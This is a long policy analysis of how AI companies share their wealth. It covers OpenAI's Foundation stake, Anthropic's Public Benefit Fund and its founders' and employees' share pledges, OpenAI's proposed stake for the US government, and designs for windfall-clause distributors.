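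Most of these directors are not OpenAI employees, and nothing in the public record shows any of them acted in bad faith. But a director who thought 26% was too little would have had to risk the company's funding to ask for more, and the board had already lost a conflict with the chief executive and staff in November 2023. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

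A fully independent board might have accepted the same terms. The capped claims were growing, investors were holding back, and a quarter of a $500 billion company was a serious offer. Moelis had also examined the transaction for Delaware. But outsiders can't check this, because neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general published an estimate of the residual's value, and no opposing party tested the price. Three months later, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other charities still doubted the Foundation's independence.

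Outside pressure kept the nonprofit in control, which was what the attorneys general and the petitioners cared about most. Nobody with comparable power insisted that the nonprofit also keep its claim to profits above the cap, and that claim disappeared. A windfall clause would face the same danger if the signatory's executives sat on the distributor's board. The contract could bar them from the board and require that any amendment have both the consent of someone independent of the company and a published valuation of what the distributor would give up.

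## What have AI companies pledged since the cap was removed?

In 2026, Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and OpenAI discussed giving up to 5% of its shares to the American government. Both plans involve shares instead of profits, so the money could arrive long before a windfall clause would pay anything. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. Under the windfall function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, a company owes nothing until its annual profit reaches about $126 billion.

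### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, a month before the company first sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced a fund. It would contribute 5% of its shares if stockholders approved, and its board could add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

In November, Anthropic's final prospectus, the document that describes a share sale to investors, gave the share count used to calculate the fund's stake, along with other details. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already transferred 846,840,960 shares to the fund, so stockholders presumably approved. The stake was 5% of the company's fully diluted shares on June 30, a count that includes shares people could still obtain through options and similar rights, and was worth $70.3 billion at the offering price of $83.

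The value of the fund's stake changes with the share price. The stock opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 on November 23, when the stake was worth about $74 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

The fund holds Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder transfers them to an unrelated party. A charity that received them would therefore gain votes, but it could not outvote Anthropic's co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share.

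Because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, Anthropic's other shareholders bear a cost only when the fund gives away shares or money. A parent company can ordinarily take assets back from a wholly owned subsidiary, so this transfer is much less final than a gift to an independent charity. By contrast, a separate nonprofit holds the roughly 26% stake in OpenAI that is meant for public benefit.

Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company instead of a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but it has not announced when the fund will start paying out.

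So far, the company has committed much less in cash. Canelakes lists $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. These total about 0.5% of the value of the fund's shares in late November.

### How far could the fund grow?

The October announcement left room for two readings of the growth rule. If Anthropic measures every 50% from the original baseline, the milestones are evenly spaced, at 1.5 times the baseline, 2 times, 2.5 times and so on. If each milestone is instead 50% above the previous one, the steps compound and the milestones get further apart. For a company worth m times the baseline, the number of completed steps is then the largest whole number n for which:

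1.5^n ≤ m

| Company's value compared with the baseline | Maximum addition if every step is measured from the baseline | Maximum addition if the steps compound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2% (1 step) | 2% (1 step) |
| 2 times | 4% (2 steps) | 2% (1 step) |
| 5 times | 16% (8 steps) | 6% (3 steps) |
| 10 times | 36% (18 steps) | 10% (5 steps) |

The prospectus supports the less generous reading. According to 日本時事新聞, the first milestone is 50% above the $83 offering price, and each later milestone is 50% above the one before. The first five are therefore $124.50, $186.75, about $280, about $420 and about $630. A tenfold rise to $830 would not reach the sixth, which is about $945.

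The stock must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days, and its average closing price over the ten trading days before the contribution must also be above it. Anthropic therefore can't make its first addition until the stock has traded for more than four months.

This condition is easier to meet than the one on the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, which requires the share price to rise more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's fund would also keep any shares it had received if the price later fell. But the Foundation has a right to its additional shares if OpenAI meets the condition, whereas Anthropic's board decides at each milestone whether to contribute anything, so the 2% is a maximum and the fund could receive nothing.

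The board has full discretion over contributions that could add about $1.6 trillion to the fund. At the first milestone, 2% of the company would be worth about $45 billion. After a tenfold rise, the fund's original shares would be worth about $700 billion. If the board had also contributed the full 2% at all five milestones, and the company had issued no other shares, the fund would own nearly 14% of Anthropic, worth about $2.3 trillion.

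A board can usually issue shares for charitable purposes without announcing milestones years in advance, so the rule gives it little new legal power. The rule's main value is that investors know what to expect and the public has a definite occasion to ask whether the board will contribute. 日本時事新聞 describes a limit on each step but none on the total.

Outside investors would struggle to block an addition. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the co-founders' special share controls the election of three of Anthropic's seven directors, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shareholders who want the board to give less therefore have little power over it, and nobody outside the company can force it to give more.

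### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The figure in that title is based on the share price in Anthropic's last private funding round. At the $83 offering price, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion, and the founders would keep about $28 billion in shares, an average of $4 billion each.

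The founders' pledge is much larger than the company's contribution to the fund, but it is not legally binding. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They also can't sell most of their shares yet, because a lockup agreement made for the share sale restricts them for up to a year, with some shares released after about 180 days.

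Past promises of this kind give some reason for doubt. Fortune reported in January that critics say most signatories of the Giving Pledge have not followed through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But he sees reason to expect more urgency from people made rich by AI, because they believe the technology could bring either great danger or great benefits.

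The founders have one less reason to delay donating than many other entrepreneurs, who lose control of their companies when they give up their shares. A founder needs to keep only 2% of the voting shares he or she held at the listing to retain a say in how the special share votes. The founders could therefore donate everything they pledged and still control the general shareholder vote. This makes the donations more likely, but it also means the founders would keep their power over Anthropic after sharing their wealth.

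### The employee match

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their donations of shares. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, Anthropic issues another 3,000, and charities receive 4,000. The other shareholders bear most of the cost, because the new shares dilute their stakes.

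*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30, 2026. Using that figure and a price of about $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would add $53 billion. Those sums imply that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-for-one match.

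日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic recorded a $2.1 billion expense for the match in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating costs. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the expense as non-cash because the company pays in shares. Most of the cost is probably still to come. Between September 30 and the prospectus in November, Anthropic issued about 28 million matching shares, 5% of the number it had reserved.

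Charities may have to wait for the money. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor give now and choose the final recipients later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so an employee could donate shares years before a working charity receives anything.

### How Anthropic reaches 20%

Anthropic said roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", the Associated Press reported in October. That figure covers the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme, but not any later additions to the fund. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, it had about 16.9 billion shares in total on June 30. The parts then add up as follows.

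| Source | Shares | Portion of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% |
| Founders' pledge | 1,352 million | 8.0% |
| Company's match | 550 million | 3.2% |
| Employees' own pledges | About 240 million | 1.4% |
| Total | About 2,990 million | 17.7% |

The last two rows are partly based on TechCrunch's estimate, and Anthropic may also count earlier donations or newer pledges. "Roughly 20%" is therefore a fair description, if slightly generous. Nearly half of the total consists of promises the founders can revoke, and Anthropic still owns the 5% in the fund, so a lawsuit could not force the company to deliver most of the 20%.

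At the offering price, the fund, the employee programme and the founders' pledge were together worth about $248 billion. This is close to the $264 billion a year that a company with profits of 2% of GWP would owe under the sketched windfall function. Anthropic's shareholders and staff would give the money only once, but they could do so while the company's profits are still a tiny fraction of that level.

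### OpenAI's offer to the American government

OpenAI proposed giving the US government 1% to 5% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, which summarized Financial Times reporting. The shares would help start a Public Wealth Fund, which OpenAI had proposed in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no stock.

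At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth between $8.5 billion and $42.6 billion. Even the larger sum is only about $125 for each American. If the fund earned 5% a year and paid it all out, each person would receive about $6 a year. To replace a significant part of people's wages, the fund would need contributions from many more companies or an enormous rise in OpenAI's value.

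Sam Altman and White House officials had been talking for more than a year before the proposal became public, but had not agreed on final terms by early July. President Donald Trump spoke favourably of making the public "a partner" in AI companies, and his administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. In October, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) still described AI companies as having only begun to sketch plans for sharing wealth. OpenAI can withdraw or reduce its offer until it signs an agreement with the government.

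The proposal differs from a windfall clause in two ways. It would benefit only Americans, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a windfall shared with the whole world. It would also give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates. Officials who expected citizens to receive OpenAI's profits might hesitate to impose rules that would reduce those profits. OpenAI could value that hesitation more than the shares it gave away.

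Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer through a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give the government 50% of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government would also get voting shares and board seats. OpenAI may favor its own offer partly because proposals like this exist, which fits the argument that companies will share voluntarily to avoid having to share more. Anthropic was reportedly not discussing a donation of shares to the government.

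### What the pledges require

| Pledge | Trigger | Amount | Can the giver back out? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first contribution to its fund | None; Anthropic has made it | 5% of the company's shares | Possibly, since Anthropic owns the fund | No outside recipient |
| Anthropic's later contributions | A share price 50% above $83, then 50% above each earlier milestone | Up to 2% of shares each time | Yes, the board decides each time | Nobody |
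| Anthropic founders' pledge | Each founder's own timetable | 80% of the founders' shares | Yes | Nobody |
| Anthropic's employee match | An employee's pledge of shares | One or three shares for each share pledged | Depends on the terms of the plan | Perhaps the employee or the charity |
| OpenAI's offer | An agreement with the American government | 1% to 5% of the company's shares | Yes, until both sides sign | Nobody yet |

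Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders with $2 million in stock between them can challenge how its directors balance their duties. They are more likely to sue the company for giving too much than for giving too little.

None of these promises binds Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or the Chinese developers. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, joined the Giving Pledge, but it covers only his personal wealth. Fortune noted reports that the investor Peter Thiel had encouraged him to abandon it.

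Google will contribute indirectly if Anthropic's fund gives its shares away. Zinner reports that Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, so it would bear roughly that portion of the cost, or nearly $10 billion at the late-November price. This doesn't oblige Google to share anything it earns from its own AI.

The pledges are also too small to make a race between companies much safer. In the earlier example with a 60% chance of disaster, that chance would fall only to about 58% if both competitors promised to donate 5% of the prize.

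### Promises made before a share sale

Anthropic announced its fund eight days before it published its registration statement and a month before it set the offering price. OpenAI's proposal became public within weeks of its preliminary filing for a listing. In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, Rao (2026) linked the announcement to the company's coming share sale and to increasingly negative public reactions to AI.

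A sceptic could reasonably see these promises as advertising, because they attract attention when a company most needs goodwill, while most of the cost comes later or depends on someone's discretion. Google prominently displayed its motto "Don't Be Evil" when it sold shares in 2004, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. Ortutay (2026) recalls that example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* and reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told her that the "real test" would come if public benefit became costly.

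A company also has good reason to make such a promise before a share sale. Investors who know about the fund can offer less for the stock, so the existing owners bear most of the fund's expected cost. If Anthropic had waited until after the sale, its new shareholders would have paid for a gift they hadn't been told about. The prospectus also warns that decisions made for the public benefit could reduce revenue, raise costs and lower earnings per share. Investors who bought after reading that warning would find it harder to complain about a donation later.

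Anthropic's pledge didn't keep investors away from its share sale. The company had marketed the shares at $70 to $78 but sold them at $83, raising a record $81.3 billion, even with a fund holding 5% of the shares and possible additions of 2%. This weakens the claim that no AI company can promise part of its wealth and still raise enough money. It doesn't show that investors would have accepted OpenAI's old cap, which could have taken nearly all of an extreme windfall, or a binding commitment to contribute the full 2% at every milestone.

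Many charities are taking the promises seriously. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty, has built up a supply chain for the mobile phones recipients need. Pollard also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The philosopher Peter Singer called this a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

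These preparations probably wouldn't give a charity a legal claim to the founders' money, because the founders have named no recipients and have said in a public filing that they may change their minds. A charity that expands in the hope of receiving their shares does so at its own risk.

The amounts are uncertain even if everyone keeps their word. TechCrunch valued the fund, the employee pledges and the match at $156 billion when Anthropic's stock traded at about $95. Canelakes calculates that the same shares were worth $144 billion four days later. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, also noted that spending large charitable sums well is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

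The first evidence of whether people will keep their pledges should come in 2027. Most employees will be free to donate their shares by late spring, and the founders' restrictions will end by November.

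## Who would receive the money, and who would decide?

Under a windfall clause, the company pays a distributor, which then chooses who benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues set four criteria for this body (effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and company buy-in) and sketched three possible distributors in an appendix, but did not offer a full plan. The OpenAI Foundation has held a fortune in AI shares since October 2025, so there is now some practical experience to compare with the theory.

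### How the criteria conflict

Effectiveness can mean doing the most good with each dollar or undoing the harm that AI causes, such as unemployment. If the aim is to undo harm, a translator in Chicago who loses her job to AI has a strong claim. If the aim is to do the most good, a family in Malawi with no protection against malaria probably has a stronger one, even if AI never affected it.

Accountability means stopping powerful people from steering the money toward narrow interests. The distributor could reward whistleblowers, submit to outside review and require two people to approve every payment.

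O'Keefe and colleagues think a legitimate process should give everyone some voice, because the clause is supposed to benefit everyone. People might elect some of the decision-makers, or international organizations might influence the spending. Individuals could also have a right to challenge the management in court, but if eight billion people could sue, the distributor might spend much of its time defending itself.

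Companies also have to find the arrangement acceptable, or they won't sign. Celebrating their generosity does little harm. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving them influence over the spending, but this would weaken accountability, because a company could favour charities that buy its products.

Effectiveness and legitimacy also conflict. The best opportunities are mostly in the poorest countries, but people elsewhere might object to receiving nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing every country a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population. Suppose a distributor has $488 billion to spend in a year, the payment from the $5 trillion example. If half went to guarantees based on population and the rest to the poorest tenth of the world's people, that tenth would get about $268 billion instead of all of it, assuming each country shared its guaranteed amount equally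 among its people. That could still be worthwhile if rich countries would otherwise block the payments.

### Three possible distributors

| Sketch | Path of the money | Who decides | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Company to fund to welfare projects | A panel of expert managers | Left open |
| Windfall Trust | Company to trust, for the equal benefit of all living people or all adults | Trustees | Left open |
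| AI for Good Fund | Company to oversight body to specialist teams called pods | The oversight body's board, then each pod | Voters elect some of the board; governments and AI companies also have places, as do development experts |

The managers of the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be experts in fields such as public health and economics, and would pay only for highly cost-effective programmes. They could come from different countries, vote anonymously and be barred from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. The fund could also cap the size of each grant to limit the damage from any one corrupt decision.

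In America, usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne: the fund's charter would give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them. This would help once the managers were in office, but it would not stop a company or government from choosing compliant managers at the start. The lack of a rule on appointments is therefore a serious gap.

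The Windfall Trust would make everyone an equal beneficiary. Its trustees could pay out money or invest it for later generations, and beneficiaries could sue them for breaching their duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would set up several such trusts in different countries and stop funding any that came under the control of people likely to misuse the money.

The trust could also offer to buy the company or its assets, which would return some of the money to investors and make signing more attractive. But if the trustees overpaid, they would be giving the public's money back to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a majority of the beneficiaries might have to approve the purchase, but that would require a vote of several billion people.

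Small payments would be another difficulty. NVIDIA would have owed $233 million for its last full fiscal year, or about 3 cents for each person in the world. The trust would have to save such sums until they were worth sending.

An independent organization that grew out of work at the Future of Life Institute now uses the name Windfall Trust. By 2025 it was mainly a research and policy group. Its Windfall Policy Atlas catalogues ways for governments and others to respond if AI disrupts the economy. The organization had no windfall to distribute, so it was not yet the global trust sketched in 2020.

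Pods in the AI for Good Fund would use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted for 2030 and which include ending poverty and hunger. One pod might work on health and another on infrastructure, and the oversight body would expand or close them according to their results. A pod could also address the effects of AI, such as unemployment.

This design gives AI companies seats on a body whose pods will need to buy AI. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a signatory donate services and deduct their value from what it owes, but only if a pod had asked for them. The contract would still need a rule for pricing the services. A company that spent $4 billion providing computing power and valued it at $10 billion would cut its real contribution by $6 billion. The focus on AI also excludes many cheap, proven programmes. This design is therefore probably the most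 attractive to companies and the least effective.

### Cash for everyone or targeted programmes?

If $488 billion were divided equally among the roughly eight billion people alive today, each would get $61 a year, or about $5 a month. By 2060, when the payment in the example would fall due, the population will probably be closer to ten billion, and each person would get about $49 a year.

| Recipients | Number of people | Payment per person each year |
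|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | $61 |
| People living on less than $3 a day | About 800 million | $610 |
| Everyone in the United States | About 340 million | $1,440 |
| Displaced workers, if there are 100 million | 100 million | $4,880 |
| Displaced workers, if there are 10 million | 10 million | $48,800 |

An extra $61 would barely matter to most people in rich countries. But $610 a year is about $1.67 a day, which would raise the income of someone living on less than $3 a day by more than half. Payments under the clause could replace a good wage only if AI displaced fairly few workers.

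Health programmes can do even more with the first few billion dollars. GiveWell has estimated that the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, for example by providing bed nets against malaria. That price can't hold for $488 billion a year, because the money would then save nearly 98 million lives, and only about 60 million people die each year from all causes. The World Health Organization's target for all malaria spending in 2023 was $8.3 billion, of which the world raised about $4 billion. A distributor could fill that gap with less than 1% of the $488 billion.

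A distributor of windfall money would soon have to pay for harder problems, such as building health systems, and each extra life would cost more to save. At some point, the next dollar would be better given to poor people as cash. If the distributor spent $50 billion a year on the best health programmes, it could still give $548 to each of the 800 million poorest people. This split seems better than spending everything on programmes or paying everyone equally.

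Equal payments to individuals have political advantages. A simple formula gives officials few opportunities for corruption, and rival companies have little reason to oppose it. But individuals can't easily use their payments to buy things that help everyone, such as medical research or an early warning system for pandemics, so even a cash scheme would need somebody to make grants.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has done with its money

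The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to the tax filing reported by Slashdot, and ended the year with interests in OpenAI worth $167 billion. Its grants equaled 0.025% of that sum, though the comparison is harsh because the Foundation received its shares only two months before the end of the year. Nearly all the money went to community groups in the United States, which received $40.5 million in December, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

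In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means protecting society from the risks of AI. Taylor's announcement gave no deadline. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly toward that commitment. At $1 billion a year, spending $25 billion would take 25 years.

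The Foundation has kept to the smaller target so far. It approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars by early December, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes one programme that provides more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers can use freely. One dataset will help AI models predict how the body absorbs potential drugs. Funding these datasets is a sensible use of charitable money, because no single institution has enough reason to pay for data that everyone can use.

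In September, critics of the restructuring reviewed the Foundation's first year (Not For Private Gain, 2026). They valued its stake at close to $200 billion and pointed out that $1 billion is less than 1% of that, whereas a private foundation would have to spend about 5% a year. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% would be about $10 billion a year, but the rule doesn't apply because it is not legally a private foundation. The slow pace is also hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's statement that he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

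Spending ten times as much would require more staff. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March and still had no chief executive in September. It called its team "still small" in a recruitment notice for more than 20 jobs. A young organization that gave away $10 billion in a hurry might waste much of it, although it could reduce that risk by giving large sums to experienced grantmakers.

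A large total can also include expenses the company would have paid anyway. In June, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. According to Not For Private Gain, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses instead. If OpenAI spends $100 million, the Foundation bears about $26 million of the cost through its stake. If the Foundation spends the $100 million itself, it bears the full cost, and OpenAI's other shareholders save about $74 million.

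### Who controls the Foundation?

By July 2026, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. That month, both boards added David Vélez, the head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the financial company BNY. Nubank and BNY are significant OpenAI customers.

The Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The Foundation says he will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the attorneys general's requirement that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. But if nobody has left, nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board can raise objections, but they don't have enough votes to decide whether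 the Foundation sells shares or gives more away.

Several of the senior staff also come from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the resilience programme, which plans to support independent testing of AI models. His knowledge is useful, but outsiders may doubt the independence of tests that he helps to fund. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the disease programme, came instead from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants.

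### A fortune in one company's shares

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI. If the company's value fell by half, the Foundation would lose more than $80 billion, over three times its $25 billion commitment. That could happen even while AI keeps improving. OpenAI's revenue did not grow between September and November 2026, and EconoTimes reported that its quarterly performance fell nearly 20% short of the company's projections.

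A charity would normally reduce this risk by selling shares and buying a mix of other investments. OpenAI's shares don't yet trade on a stock exchange, so the Foundation would have to find private buyers. To raise $10 billion at the March 2026 valuation, it would need to sell about 1.2% of the company. Heavy selling by the Foundation, which controls the company, might also alarm other investors and lower the price.

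The Foundation has one good reason to keep some of the shares. If OpenAI makes a fortune by replacing workers, the Foundation will become richer just as more people need help. But if a rival replaces the workers, or competition keeps everyone's profits low, people could lose their jobs while the Foundation's wealth shrinks.

The shares also give the Foundation a financial interest in OpenAI releasing new AI models. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but if a halt lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion in value. That is fourteen times what the Foundation planned to spend in its first full year of grantmaking. A director could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than delaying the release.

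So far, the committee has been willing to use its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. Such decisions would be easier if the Foundation sold shares, because its grants would depend less on the company's success.

### How Anthropic's fund compares

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
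|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Separate nonprofit | Company that Anthropic wholly owns |
| Who chooses its leaders | The Foundation's own board | Anthropic |
| Outside supervision | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None announced |
| Minimum yearly spending | None | None |
| Recipients | Hundreds of nonprofits, as well as universities | None announced |

Three days after Anthropic announced its fund, the company had not said who would oversee it or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic did mention possible donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". It gave AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem that might need bolder action. The fund could act more freely than a charity because a company can make payments to displaced workers without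 having to show that each one serves a charitable purpose.

The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger outside supervision than Anthropic's fund. Anthropic may have an advantage because the financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors, whereas most of the Foundation's directors also owe duties to OpenAI's business. But Anthropic's directors owe duties to Anthropic's business too, and they can decide how much the fund gives away. Anthropic could make the fund more accountable by giving it independent managers and letting an outside body sue them, as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed for their expert fund.

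Neither arrangement does much for legitimacy. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic elects the people who decide, and the intended beneficiaries have no vote.

### Does the money stop at the border?

O'Keefe and colleagues chose the whole world as their default because many of the problems AI may cause are global. They leave open whether countries should receive equal amounts, whether shares should depend on population and whether poorer countries should get more. If the 193 members of the United Nations split $488 billion equally, each would get about $2.5 billion, or roughly $250,000 for every resident of Tuvalu and less than $2 for every resident of India.

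The OpenAI Foundation's community fund has committed $100 million over two rounds to groups in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The second round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The Foundation's mission is to benefit "all of humanity", but its agreement with California also commits it to hold charitable assets for the benefit of Californians. Its scientific grants fit the global mission better, because a treatment that comes from open data can help patients anywhere.

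OpenAI's offer of up to 5% of its shares to the American government could shift more of the benefit to one country. OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, including the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied the full 5%, its stake would fall from about 26% to 21%. About $43 billion meant for humanity would then go to Americans, and OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing.

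The host country has a claim to some of the money because it supplies the courts, power grids and educated workers an AI company depends on. Its voters would also be more willing to defend the payments if they received some of the money. These are good reasons to give the host country a share, but not to let it keep everything, because AI companies also rely on customers and data from around the world.

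Displaced workers have a different claim, based on harm rather than nationality. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that the companies themselves present wealth-sharing as a response to disruption at work. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, because a company that dismisses people after buying an AI system may also have lost customers or moved the work abroad. Broad support for unemployed people would avoid the need to investigate why each person lost their job, but it would include many whom AI had not harmed.

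A programme for displaced workers would also have to cover workers outside the host country. If American companies replace a call centre in Manila with AI, the workers there lose their income, while the American government collects most of the tax on the AI company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues note that taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them. The best argument for spending most of a windfall abroad is that workers in Manila, unlike those in the host country, can't vote for a government that taxes the company.

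But their governments may want other things more than cash. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) considers three things that countries could share: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and the financial proceeds. A government that wants to develop its own technology might prefer computing power to a yearly payment. But sharing the technology could spread dangerous capabilities, a risk that cash largely avoids. A country that receives only cash, though, still depends on a foreign company for the AI its businesses and hospitals use.

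## Can voluntary pledges serve as the general rule for wealth acquired by AI?

In law, a default rule applies when nobody has agreed on or enacted another. If someone dies without a will, for example, the law determines who inherits. In everyday use, a default is the arrangement people start from and usually keep, such as a pension plan that enrols new employees unless they opt out.

A windfall clause binds only the companies that sign it, so it can't be a default in the legal sense. A company that signs nothing pays its taxes, and the rest of its profit belongs to its shareholders. A pledge could still become a default in the everyday sense if signing were so normal that a company had to explain why it hadn't signed.

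Companies have occasionally given away a set share of their profits. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American companies formed an informal "5 percent club" whose members donated 5% of their pre-tax earnings, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. Google said in 2004 that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it did so the next year. But the club's standard never became general, and the typical large company still gives far less.

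### What could make a pledge the starting point?

A legislature could write a windfall clause into company law and let companies opt out. Most companies would probably keep it, since they would never owe anything. The clause matters only for companies with a serious chance of a windfall, and they would have the most reason to opt out. Opting out would at least be public, so voters and employees could criticize it. If the legislature removed the right to opt out, the clause would become a tax.

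Governments could also attach conditions to the money they already give companies. When American cities subsidize a sports arena, the contract sometimes contains a "windfall clause" that gives the public a share if the owner later sells the team for a huge profit. AI companies receive much larger benefits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, including $18.7 billion for Microsoft. Congress could offer such breaks only to companies that sign a windfall clause.

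Tax breaks might persuade some companies to make the pledge. For a company with a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2035, the sketched clause costs the equivalent of about $20.7 billion a year, only slightly more than Microsoft's tax breaks. But the pledge would have to remain binding even if the company gave up the tax breaks. Otherwise, a company about to earn 2% of gross world product would give up $19 billion in tax breaks to avoid paying $264 billion under the pledge.

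A licence would be stronger. A government could forbid companies, including foreign ones, to sell large AI models in its market unless they had signed a pledge. Signing would then be voluntary only for companies willing to give up that market.

Investors could make the clause common without government action. Startups often raise money on standard contracts, and including the clause in them would bind companies while a windfall was still remote. But the investors would bear much of the cost, and OpenAI's investors wanted its profit cap removed. Public pension funds may be the most likely supporters, because the workers they serve could lose their jobs to AI. Funds such as CalPERS, which serves public employees in California, also have some bargaining power because they own hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of private enterprise. But a promising startup with several offers could choose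 an investor who didn't ask for a clause.

The methods most likely to work therefore all depend on a government, which weakens the main attraction of a voluntary pledge.

### Four cases that test a pledge

A windfall clause binds only the companies that sign it. Suppose two companies each earn profits equal to 2% of gross world product, but only one has signed. The clause would collect $264 billion, or about 5% of their combined profit of $5.05 trillion. A tax with the same brackets would collect twice as much because it would apply to both companies.

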